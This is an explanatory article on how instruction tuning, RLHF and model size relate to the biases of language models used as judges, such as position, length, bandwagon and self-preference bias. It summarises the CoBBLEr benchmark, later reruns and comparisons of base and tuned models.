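# How instruction tuning, RLHF and model size change the biases of language models used as judges

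## Language models as judges, and the training steps that shape them

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, most often text written by another language model. Developers turned to such judges because chatbots answer open questions, which have no answer key and so can't be graded by a simple program, while human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied the method systematically and described several ways it can go wrong. For example, a judge may change its verdict when the two answers swap places, or favor the longer answer regardless of quality. Researchers have since tried to find out where these biases come from. Possible sources include the model's size and the several stages of its training.

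### What a judge receives and returns

In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a user's question, two answers labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and a list of criteria. Zheng and colleagues asked their judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then chooses A, B or a tie. Their prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, which suggests that the researchers did not trust a model to do so without being told.

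A judge can also grade a single answer, usually with a number; Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10. Comparisons pick up finer differences than scores do, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scores avoid that problem, though they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge changes. For mathematics questions, either prompt can include a correct solution for the judge to check against.

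In one of their examples, a user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A says three times, with small variations, that the money supply increases. Assistant B writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, chooses B as more helpful and detailed and faults A for repetition. Most readers would probably choose B too. But B says that bond purchases may raise interest rates, when they tend to lower them, and GPT-4 still calls the answer accurate.

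Verdicts like this one feed into public leaderboards. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses judges to grade long office tasks, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The judges either pass or fail a submission on a single requirement, or choose between two submissions on the depth of the analysis or how professional the document looks. For each type of verdict, the firm keeps a panel of three judges from three developers and samples one of them to decide each case, to reduce bias towards submissions from a judge's own model family.

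Developers also use judges to train new models. A model can replace a person in choosing the better of two answers, many thousands of times over. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the makers of OLMo 3, a family of open models, had GPT-4.1 pick winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 other models for part of their training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such feedback may inherit the judge's biases. If it does, a flaw in one company's judge can end up in another company's model.

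The third common use is quality control. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a Google guide from Chrome for Developers, describes a judge for testing a tool that writes company mottos. The judge receives the motto and the company's name, description, audience and desired tone, then returns a brief rationale and the word PASS or FAIL. For example, "YOLO with your money!" fails for "Summit Bank", which wants to sound trustworthy and serious. The guide suggests a cheap, fast judge for daily checks on new code and a more powerful one for the final tests before release. Google has also cautioned that LLM judges "are not objective arbiters of truth", as quoted by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

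### How a model is made

A language model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together determine what text it produces. They start out random. Training changes them in many small steps to bring the output closer to a target, and the stages of training differ mainly in what that target is.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The result is a base model, which is awkward to use as an assistant because it continues the user's text instead of answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). In the Federal Reserve example, Assistant A was the base model LLaMA-13B, and Assistant B was Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations.

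Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it normally starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions, pair each with a good response, and train the model to imitate the responses. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the model still learns to predict the next token, but now on these pairs of prompts and responses. A model that has learned to respond to instructions can also act as a judge in the usual sense, reading the grading instructions and returning a verdict in the specified format.

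Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on comparisons between answers, whereas instruction tuning trains it on example answers to copy. The instruction-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings so that it can score new answers. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview, attributes this pipeline to Ouyang and colleagues, whose work produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. They also usually repeat the process, collecting new comparisons and updating the reward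 model as they go.

RLHF is an obvious possible source of bias because it trains the model on people's judgements of answers. If raters tended to like long answers, for example, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model may learn to write them. That would be a bias in the model's writing, and it would not by itself show that RLHF also changes how the model grades other models' writing.

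Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant of RLHF that needs less computation. It uses the same kind of data, pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but no reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Instead, developers train the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Any slant in the preferences can reach the model through either method, so the two can be grouped together when discussing bias.

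More recent pipelines add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program checks whether the model has succeeded, for example whether the result of a sum matches or a piece of code passes its tests. Much of the training of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, works this way. Raters' preferences play no part in this step, but they have usually shaped the model earlier. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family, go through instruction tuning, then DPO, then training on checkable answers. The word "Instruct" in a released model's name may mean instruction tuning alone or the whole sequence.

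### Size, and why family matters

A model's size is its number of parameters. LLaMA-13B, for example, has 13 billion. Larger models have more room to store what they learn, and they generally know more and reason better, but they cost more to train and run.

Isolating the effect of size on a bias would require changing only the size. The closest available option is to compare models within a family, a set of models from one developer and generation that share a training recipe and differ mainly in their number of parameters. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses such a pair, Google's T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Even within a family, it is necessary to check how each model was trained, because developers sometimes train their small models partly on the output of their large ones.

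Comparisons across model families are much harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) sorted sixteen models into four groups by size. The group above 100 billion parameters consisted of GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT, all from OpenAI. The group below 10 billion included Mistral-Instruct, OLMo, Koala and WizardLM, whose developers used different data and tuning methods. A gap between those two groups might be due to size, but it might equally be due to how OpenAI trains its models.

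### Biases in decisions and biases in grading

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in choices that comes from something that should be irrelevant to them. GPT-4's approval of the paragraph on interest rates looks like a judgement error, in which the model lacked some knowledge or failed to apply it. It would be a bias if GPT-4 overlooked the mistake because the answer was long, but a single wrong verdict is not enough to tell whether that happened.

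Much of the controlled work on training and bias studies decisions that the model makes for itself, in experiments that psychologists first designed for people. Itzhak and colleagues tested models for three biases. The first is the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome. People tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth more on average ($3,200). When the chances are 25% for the $3,000 and 20% for the $4,000, people tend to choose the larger prize, although the ratio between the two chances is the same. The second is the decoy effect. The model chooses between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one, then chooses again after the researchers add a third phone that resembles one of the two but is worse in every respect. Adding this phone can shift choices towards the similar, better one. The third is belief bias,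 the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, and the flaw is easier to see when invented words replace "diamonds" and "gems".

Biases in grading arise when the model compares or scores answers to somebody's question. Four of them matter most here:

- Position bias is favouring an answer for its place in the prompt, such as the one that comes first. Some papers call it order bias.
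- Length bias, also known as verbosity or salience bias, is favouring an answer because it is longer.
- Bandwagon bias is favouring an answer because the prompt includes a claim that most people prefer it. Koo and colleagues used sentences such as "85% believe that System Star is better."
- Self-preference, or egocentric or self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) gives a longer list that includes authority bias, where a reference to an authoritative source sways the verdict. Length bias and self-preference are harder to identify than the others, because a longer answer may really be better, and a strong model acting as judge may really have written the better answer.

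The experiments on decisions do not show that a training stage which strengthens the decoy effect also makes a model a worse judge. They cannot measure self-preference, because none of the gambles or phones is the model's own work. They also average out position bias, a central worry in grading, because Itzhak and colleagues presented the options in every possible order to keep a preference for the first option from distorting their results. Results about decisions can suggest which biases to look for in grading, but those biases still have to be tested on grading tasks.

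### Three questions and one obstacle

Instruction tuning, RLHF and greater model size could each plausibly increase or reduce bias. Tuning might add bias because the people who write the demonstrations and rank the answers have biases of their own. It might also remove some, because a tuned model is better at following an instruction to ignore length. Large models have more capacity to ignore irrelevant cues, but also more capacity to learn the subtle habits of the people whose text they are trained on. Some biases may also arise before tuning. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the way these networks process text from left to right. They also gave RLHF as the reason to expect a model's verdicts to resemble human ones.

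Measuring the effect of instruction tuning, RLHF or model size requires comparing models that differ only in that factor: a base model and its instruction-tuned version, a model before and after RLHF, or a small and a large model from the same family. Commercial models seldom allow these comparisons. If a company's new model changes its verdict less often than last year's when the order of the answers is swapped, we can't tell from the verdicts which difference between the models is responsible. The new model may well be larger, and its instruction data, human comparisons and reward model are all different. Often the base version is also unavailable. OpenAI never released GPT-4's, so Itzhak and colleagues could use GPT-4 only as a point of reference.

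Open models are better for this research because a researcher can test the same network after each stage of training. Base models are still hard to compare with tuned ones, however, because a tuned model states its choice in words when asked, whereas a base model may respond to a question with more questions. Itzhak and colleagues therefore gave the base models a fixed set of possible answers and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. They used a different method for the tuned models, so some of the difference between a base model and its tuned version could come from the method.

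## How a judge's bias is measured, and what a sixteen-model comparison found

Position bias is the easiest bias to test for, because a researcher can move an answer without changing its wording. In an order-swapped test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, once in each order. A judge that goes by position rather than content picks the same slot both times, and so picks a different answer each time.

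### What chance looks like

When a judge sees answers X and Y in both orders, there are four possible results: it picks X twice, Y twice, the first slot twice or the last slot twice. A judge choosing at random would produce each result 25% of the time, so it would seem to prefer the first slot on a quarter of the pairs and the last slot on another quarter. Koo and colleagues simulated random choices for their comparison of sixteen judges and got 24% for the first slot and 25% for the last.

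ChatGPT, one of the sixteen models, picked the first slot in both orders on 38% of pairs and the last slot in both orders on 3%. Its verdict therefore changed on 41% of pairs when the answers swapped places, which is only somewhat better than the 50% expected from random choice. In more than nine in ten of those cases it favored the first slot, whereas random choice would favor each slot equally often.

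InstructGPT's verdict changed when the answers were swapped on 38% of pairs, almost as often as ChatGPT's, but it leaned mildly the other way, favoring the first slot on 14% of pairs and the last on 24%. It helps to report both percentages because a single "flip rate" would make the two judges look alike.

Koo and colleagues counted a judge as biased when it scored above the random level, but a judge that does no better than random choice is useless. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) reports the same scores as probabilities and sets a stricter standard. A judge that ignores order scores 0 for both the first and last slots, while random choice gives 0.25 for each. By that standard, position still decided nearly a quarter of GPT-4's pairs, with 0.17 for the first slot and 0.06 for the last.

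Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to order. Koo and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 1.0, at which a model chooses its words partly at random, so a judge without a strong preference between two answers may choose differently when given the same prompt again. Suppose a judge picks X with probability q whatever the order. Across the two orders, it picks the first slot twice with probability q(1 − q) and the last slot twice with probability (1 − q)q. Noise alone makes these two outcomes equally likely, so it could explain about 0.03 of ChatGPT's 0.38, and the rest requires a real preference for the first slot.

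A more direct check is to repeat the test without swapping the answers. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open models, set to always choose the most probable next token. On 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. On the full set of 534 pairs, swapping made the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, reverse its verdict 50.4% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

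Commercial judges are less steady. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical prompts ten times to four judges on a cloud platform, with the temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from its usual verdict about 5% of the time overall and about 40% of the time on items where its verdict varied at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely changed its verdict (0.13%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached between 5% and 10%. If a commercial judge changes 8% of its verdicts after the answers are swapped, some or all of those changes could therefore be noise, and the only way to find out is to repeat the prompts with the answers in the same order.

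Noise and lean can also vary separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same answers 50 times on each of 29 questions. The models disagreed with their own majority verdict at nearly the same rate, 13.3% and 13.9%. But GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be. However, Yagubyan shuffled the answer order between trials, so part of the apparent noise may be a position effect.

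The same design works for other cues. To test for bandwagon bias, the researcher leaves the answers in place and moves the claim about the majority: in one prompt most people prefer X, in the other most people prefer Y. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks whichever answer the claim favours, both times. Again an indifferent judge scores 0 and a coin 0.25. Length needs a different measure, since nobody can move length from one answer to the other without rewriting both. The usual figure is the share of verdicts that go to the longer answer, with 0.5 as the neutral point. (Experiments on decisions, as opposed to grading, mostly compare choices with and without the cue and subtract one rate from the other.)

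### Bias and judgement error

A judge that passes the order-swapped test can still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues used pairs from JudgeBench, in which one answer is known to be better. When their judges gave the same verdict in both orders, that verdict was correct only 60% to 69% of the time. If they reversed themselves, the first verdict was right about half the time, which is close to what one would expect because exactly one of two contradictory verdicts is correct.

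A steady but wrong verdict is usually a judgement error. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the distinction a formal shape. Ideally, a verdict J depends only on how well each answer does the task:

J = f(Q₁, Q₂)

In practice it may also depend on irrelevant features of the answers, Z₁ and Z₂, such as tone or formatting, and on the surrounding context C, such as a claim about what most people prefer:

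J = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)

A judge is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when Z or C changes but quality stays fixed. It makes a judgement error if it gets Q wrong.

One example of an error that Zhou and colleagues give is a judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7. They complain that earlier benchmarks classified such failures as bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* has a category named "fallacy-oversight bias", which it tested by having GPT-4-Turbo scramble the logic of the better answer and then asking the judges to compare the pair again. Zhou and colleagues have a point, because a judge is supposed to assess an answer's logic. A judge that misses a fallacy has failed at that task without being misled by any irrelevant cue.

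A judge can reach a wrong verdict because it lacks the ability to judge the question or because it is biased, and only comparing its verdicts with and without the suspected source of bias can show which. Suppose one answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, the other claims the reverse and cites an invented reference work, the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)", and the judge picks the second. If it still picks that answer when the citation is removed, it can't compare decimals. If it picks the correct answer without the citation but switches when the citation is added, it has an authority bias.

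Zhou and colleagues built their main measure on this idea. They take the verdicts that a judge gets right on the original pair, add the cue in favour of the worse answer, and count how many of those verdicts turn wrong:

bias sensitivity = (right without the cue and wrong with it) ÷ (right without the cue)

Two judges can be equally accurate and still differ in bias on this measure. Two of the reward models tested, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, picked the better answer about 83% of the time on the original pairs. The cues then overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

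Bias sensitivity can also mislead when used alone. A judge that picked at random would reverse half of its correct verdicts on a second reading, so it would appear extremely biased even though the cue had no effect. Counting changes from wrong to right as well helps separate bias from randomness. Across all the cues, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, which shows a strong bias towards the answers with the cue. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. That difference is still too large for chance, but much of the model's 10.2% sensitivity may be ordinary inconsistency on difficult pairs.

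A larger or better-tuned judge may make fewer errors while keeping the same biases, so a rise in accuracy is not evidence that a bias has gone away.

### The CoBBLEr comparison

The first broad comparison of biases in LLM judges was CoBBLEr, the Cognitive Bias Benchmark for LLMs as Evaluators. Koo and colleagues released it in 2023 and published a peer-reviewed version in 2024. They tested sixteen models on a grading task and described the models as ranging from about 3 billion to more than 175 billion parameters.

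The 50 questions came from two existing collections, 25 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and 25 from a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. One question was whether basil is safe from hypervitaminosis D, a disease caused by too much vitamin D. It is, because basil contains vitamins A, B, C, E and K but not D. Each model answered all 50 questions and then judged the answers of every model, including its own. Fifteen models make 105 pairings, so each judge compared 5,250 pairs of answers, each in both orders. The researchers later added a sixteenth model, LLaMA-2.

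The judge received a question, a reference answer and two responses, and had to choose the more coherent response. The responses were labeled "System Star" and "System Square", and the judge had to reply "System _ is better" with no explanation. This format is stricter than the one described earlier for GPT-4, which let the judge explain itself first.

Koo and colleagues measured four biases with a plain prompt and called them implicit: position bias, length bias, self-preference, and a naming effect they labelled compassion fade, after a term from psychology. The naming test replaces the aliases with real model names and checks whether the verdicts change. Two more biases, which they called induced, need an extra sentence in the prompt. To test for bandwagon bias, they added the false claim about an 85% majority. To test for distraction, they added an irrelevant remark about one of the models,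 such as that it likes to eat apples and oranges or has been all around Europe two times.

The following figures are a selection from their results. "Valid" is the average share of replies from which they could extract a verdict.

| Judge | Parameters | First slot twice | Last slot twice | Longer answer | Bandwagon | Distraction | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
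| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| ChatGPT | 175B | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| InstructGPT | 175B | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2 | 70B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Cohere | 54B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Alpaca | 13B | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna | 13B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
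| OpenAssistant | 12B | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7B | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| WizardLM | 7B | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Koala | 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Most judges favoured one position, but some preferred the first answer and others the last. Alpaca, WizardLM and Baize favoured the last. Baize, another 7-billion-parameter model, picked the last answer in both orders on 95% of pairs.

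Larger models chose the longer answer more often. The average share of verdicts for the longer answer was about 0.62 in the group above 100 billion parameters, 0.56 in the next largest, and close to 0.5 in the two smallest. This may be length bias, or larger models may be better at noticing when a longer answer is better. Koo and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by splitting the results according to whether large or small models had written the answers, and described the differences as small. But GPT-4's share was 0.71 for answers from large models and 0.46 for answers from small ones, a reversal that a simple preference for length should not produce.

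In the test for bandwagon bias, ChatGPT picked whichever answer the false statistic favoured on 86% of pairs and InstructGPT did so on 85%, while GPT-4 never did. The three models with 12 to 13 billion parameters were the most easily distracted, following the irrelevant remark on about 80% of pairs.

Together, the last two tests suggest that a high bandwagon score can have two causes. Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant followed a remark about fruit about as often as a statistic about public opinion, so they may have picked whichever system the extra sentence mentioned. ChatGPT followed the statistic but not the remark about fruit, which suggests that it responded to the meaning of the sentence.

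Koo and colleagues ran a further test on eight of the models, and it supports this reading. They changed the stated share of people who preferred the named system to 0%. ChatGPT's score fell from 0.86 to 0 and Cohere's from 0.82 to 0, but Vicuna's fell only from 0.81 to 0.79 and Alpaca's only to 0.52. So a model has to understand the claim before the claim itself can sway it, and better comprehension could then make the bias worse. GPT-4 apparently understood the claim and disregarded it.

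Koo and colleagues concluded that making models larger does not reduce the implicit biases. These biases contributed about equally to the total bias in each size group. When they averaged all six biases, the group just above 10 billion parameters was the most biased.

### People under the same tests

Koo and colleagues also ran two studies with crowd workers. In the first, six people ranked thirteen models' answers to each of the 50 questions. The researchers compared these rankings with the ones implied by each judge's verdicts, using a measure known as rank-biased overlap. It takes the top d places of both lists, for every depth d from 1 to 13, and works out what share of the entries they have in common. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink as d grows:

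RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (number of shared entries in the top d ÷ d)

With p at about 0.8, the value they used, the first five places carry around 86% of the weight.

The average overlap between people and models was 0.44, which the paper's abstract gives as 44%. This figure measures how similar their rankings were, not the share of answers on which they agreed. Two random rankings of thirteen items would score about 0.31, and the six people averaged only 0.54 with one another, so the models were a little over halfway from chance to the level of agreement among people. The two larger size groups scored 0.48 and 0.49 and the two smaller ones 0.37 and 0.41. Judges above 40 billion parameters therefore matched people better, even though their implicit biases were no weaker.

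The second study gave people four of the bias tests. For each test, 75 workers compared pairs of answers to 25 of the questions. They picked the slot they favoured more in both orders on 20% of pairs (32% for Vicuna), and 52% of their choices went to the longer answer (53% for Vicuna). They followed the false majority on 47% of pairs (81% for Vicuna) and the irrelevant remark on 35% (78% for Vicuna). Koo and colleagues made this comparison and concluded that most models have these biases more strongly than people do.

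That holds for Vicuna but not for every judge in the study. GPT-4 scored lower than the crowd workers on position, bandwagon and distraction, and only slightly higher on length. The human figures are also rough. A worker who clicked at random would score 0.25 on the distraction test, so carelessness could account for much of the workers' 0.35. But workers followed the majority claim well above the chance rate, so it is possible that models learn this bias from human text or human raters.

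### What it can show about size and tuning

CoBBLEr's size groups can't isolate a cause, because they mix model families and tuning methods, but some contrasts in the table count against size as the main explanation. Koo and colleagues list ChatGPT and InstructGPT at the same 175 billion parameters, yet the irrelevant remark swayed ChatGPT on 6% of pairs and InstructGPT on 54%. The same remark almost never swayed Mistral-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, but it swayed Alpaca, which is nearly twice as large, on 81% of pairs. Something in how the developers trained these models must matter a great deal for distraction, but the models differ in too many ways to identify it from the table.

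An appendix to the study compares sizes within two families, which is closer to what the question needs. The results point in different directions:

| Judge | First slot twice | Longer answer | Bandwagon | Distraction | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
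| Vicuna 7B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

In LLaMA-2, position bias and bandwagon bias both fall steadily as the model grows. In Vicuna, the largest model has by far the strongest position bias and the strongest length bias. The two families suggest opposite effects of size, and two are too few to settle the question. The last column also shows a problem with the LLaMA-2 trend.

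Some replies contained no usable verdict because the model repeated the prompt or carried on writing one of the answers instead of choosing. Koo and colleagues left these replies out of the scores, so they measured each judge's bias only on the prompts where it gave a usable verdict. For LLaMA-2 70B, that was only 17% of the prompts in the order test. Its improvement over the smaller versions might be real, or those prompts might be unusually easy cases.

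Valid rates especially complicate research on tuning, because one of the main things instruction tuning teaches is how to follow a format. A base model and its tuned version may give valid verdicts on different sets of pairs, and that alone could make their bias scores differ.

Koo and colleagues suggested that the models with very low rates of usable verdicts (LLaMA, LLaMA-2, Koala and OLMo) had probably not been instruction-tuned. This is plausible for the original LLaMA, a base model. It doesn't fit Koala, which was tuned on conversations but gave usable verdicts only 25% of the time. It also doesn't explain why LLaMA-2 followed the format 98% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 54% at 70 billion, unless the three versions were tuned differently.

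The researchers also ran the three OpenAI models and Vicuna, but not the others, with a tool that gives more control over what a model writes. They acknowledge that prompts written for each model might have produced clearer results.

Reading unusable replies more leniently can recover many of them. Sumita and colleagues repeated the distraction test with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and at first could use only 71% of its replies. When they accepted any reply that made clear which answer was better, the share rose to 100%. The distraction score hardly changed, from 0.001 to 0.004, so excluding the unusable replies had not hidden any bias in this case.

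Unreadable verdicts are still a problem with newer models. In one pilot study, Ayyagari found that about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable until the software forced the model to fill in a fixed field. To compare their four judges on the same pairs, Shaik and colleagues kept only those on which every judge gave a valid verdict in both orders. This excluded about 14% of the JudgeBench pairs and 25% of a second set.

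Self-preference is the weakest of the six measurements. GPT-4 picked its own answer in both orders on 78% of the pairs that included one, and ChatGPT did so on 58%, but GPT-4 probably also wrote the best answers in the group. Koo and colleagues replied that several judges each preferred their own work, and they can't all be right. They also found that an automatic measure of textual similarity rated the models' answers about equally close to the reference answers. The first argument shows that some judges favour themselves, but not which ones or by how much. The second is weak because an answer can closely resemble the reference and still be wrong on the point that matters. Later work corrected properly for quality.

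### Later reruns

The models in CoBBLEr are now obsolete, and Koo and colleagues expected their figures to date quickly. Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) have since run the benchmark on newer judges in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, testing seven general-purpose models alongside judges of their own. The general-purpose models' bandwagon scores were 0.88 for GPT-3.5, 0.54 for Mistral-Nemo, 0.52 for Mistral-7B and 0.25 for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all scored between 0.08 and 0.10, so the strongest models of 2024 were much harder to sway than ChatGPT was in 2023.

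The reruns also show how much the scores depend on the details of the test. On the bandwagon test, Sumita and colleagues got 0.52 for GPT-3.5, while the other two teams got 0.86 and 0.88. For GPT-4 they got 0.21, compared with 0.00 and 0.10. All three teams found GPT-4 more resistant than GPT-3.5, but by widely varying margins.

The naming effect is even less stable. In the original study, using real names changed how often GPT-4 favoured a position: it picked the first slot twice on 46% of pairs and the last slot twice on 33%, up from 17% and 6%. Hsu and colleagues found a similarly large effect for GPT-4-Turbo, with a score of 0.40. Sumita and colleagues found almost none, with 6% and 7% under real names against 6% and 9% under aliases. Different model versions and prompts may explain the difference, but an effect found in only two of three studies is a poor basis for conclusions about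 training.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a judge's score as much as the choice of model. When Sumita and colleagues added a sentence warning the judge about the bandwagon effect, GPT-3.5's score halved to 0.26, close to GPT-4's score without a warning. When they instead asked GPT-3.5 to answer as most people would, its score rose to 0.96. A gap between two models on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about their training.

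Some later papers average each judge's CoBBLEr scores into a single number. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) reports an average of 0.13 for judges trained specially for evaluation and 0.31 for GPT-4. These averages are hard to interpret because the tests have different neutral points. Hsu and colleagues, for example, treat a lower score as better on every test, but a fair score on the length test is about 0.5, and a score well below that indicates a bias towards short answers.

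For models released in 2025, the closest equivalent is the bandwagon test of Zhou and colleagues, in which the judge is always told, falsely, that a majority prefers the worse answer. This claim overturned 22.6% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts, 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 15.1% of DeepSeek-R1's and 8.8% of o4-mini's. The figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which allows comparison with the older studies, was 43.6%. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also includes a bandwagon test, for judges with and without reasoning.

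The newer judges are clearly harder to sway than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but none of them is immune, and the larger ones are not consistently more resistant. Qwen3-8B lost 21.7% of its correct verdicts, about the same as Kimi K2, which is more than a hundred times larger. Before the claim appeared, o4-mini and Kimi K2 were almost equally accurate on these pairs, at 73% and 72%, but the claim overturned more than twice as many of Kimi K2's correct verdicts as o4-mini's.

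## Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

CoBBLEr compared finished models, so it could not show the effect of any one stage of training. Few studies have compared models before and after tuning on grading itself. Itzhak and colleagues tested decision-making this way, and other researchers have made similar comparisons on multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options can sway a model much as the order of two answers sways a judge.

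### Three tests and one score

The tests for the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias each have two versions, one with a cue that misleads people and one without it. In one decoy prompt, the model chooses between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The cue is a third phone that costs $438 and is also rated 60, which makes the $350 phone look like a good deal. In the certainty test, the cue is that the smaller prize is guaranteed. In the belief test, the cue is the use of names of real things instead of invented words such as "zint" and "thade".

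One option in each test is the target, which the cue should make more attractive. In these examples it is the $350 phone and the smaller, safer prize. The bias score is a subtraction:

bias score = (share choosing the target with the cue) − (share choosing the target without it)

A model that chooses the target in 90% of prompts with the cue and 70% of prompts without it scores 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the cue moved the model in the same direction as it moves people.

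The decoy test gives two scores, because the target can be the more expensive or the cheaper of the two original products. Belief bias also gives two. Its target is the correct answer, and its cue is a conclusion that common sense supports. One score measures how much more often the model accepts valid arguments when their conclusions are believable than when they use invented words. The other measures how much more often it rejects invalid arguments when their conclusions are unbelievable. A positive score therefore means that the model got more answers right, but for a reason unrelated to logic. As the paper defines them, neither score includes arguments that set logic against common sense, like the earlier one about transparent diamonds.

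The researchers filled templates with different values to produce several thousand prompts. The products were frying pans, phones, cars and houses, at prices from $9.99 to $500,000.

### What changed after tuning

Itzhak and colleagues tested three model families. Two of them pair a base model with its instruction-tuned version, T5 with Flan-T5 and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct. The third consists of OpenAI's base GPT-3 model, davinci, and two later versions: text-davinci-002, which they treat as instruction-tuned, and text-davinci-003, which adds RLHF. The T5 figures here are for the 11-billion-parameter version.

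| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
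| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

On the certainty effect and both belief scores, every tuned model scored higher than its base model. Some gaps were very large. Flan-T5 accepted valid arguments 50 percentage points more often when the conclusion was believable, while T5 accepted them slightly less often. Two increases were not statistically significant: T5 to Flan-T5 on the certainty effect, and davinci to text-davinci-002 on the belief score for valid arguments.

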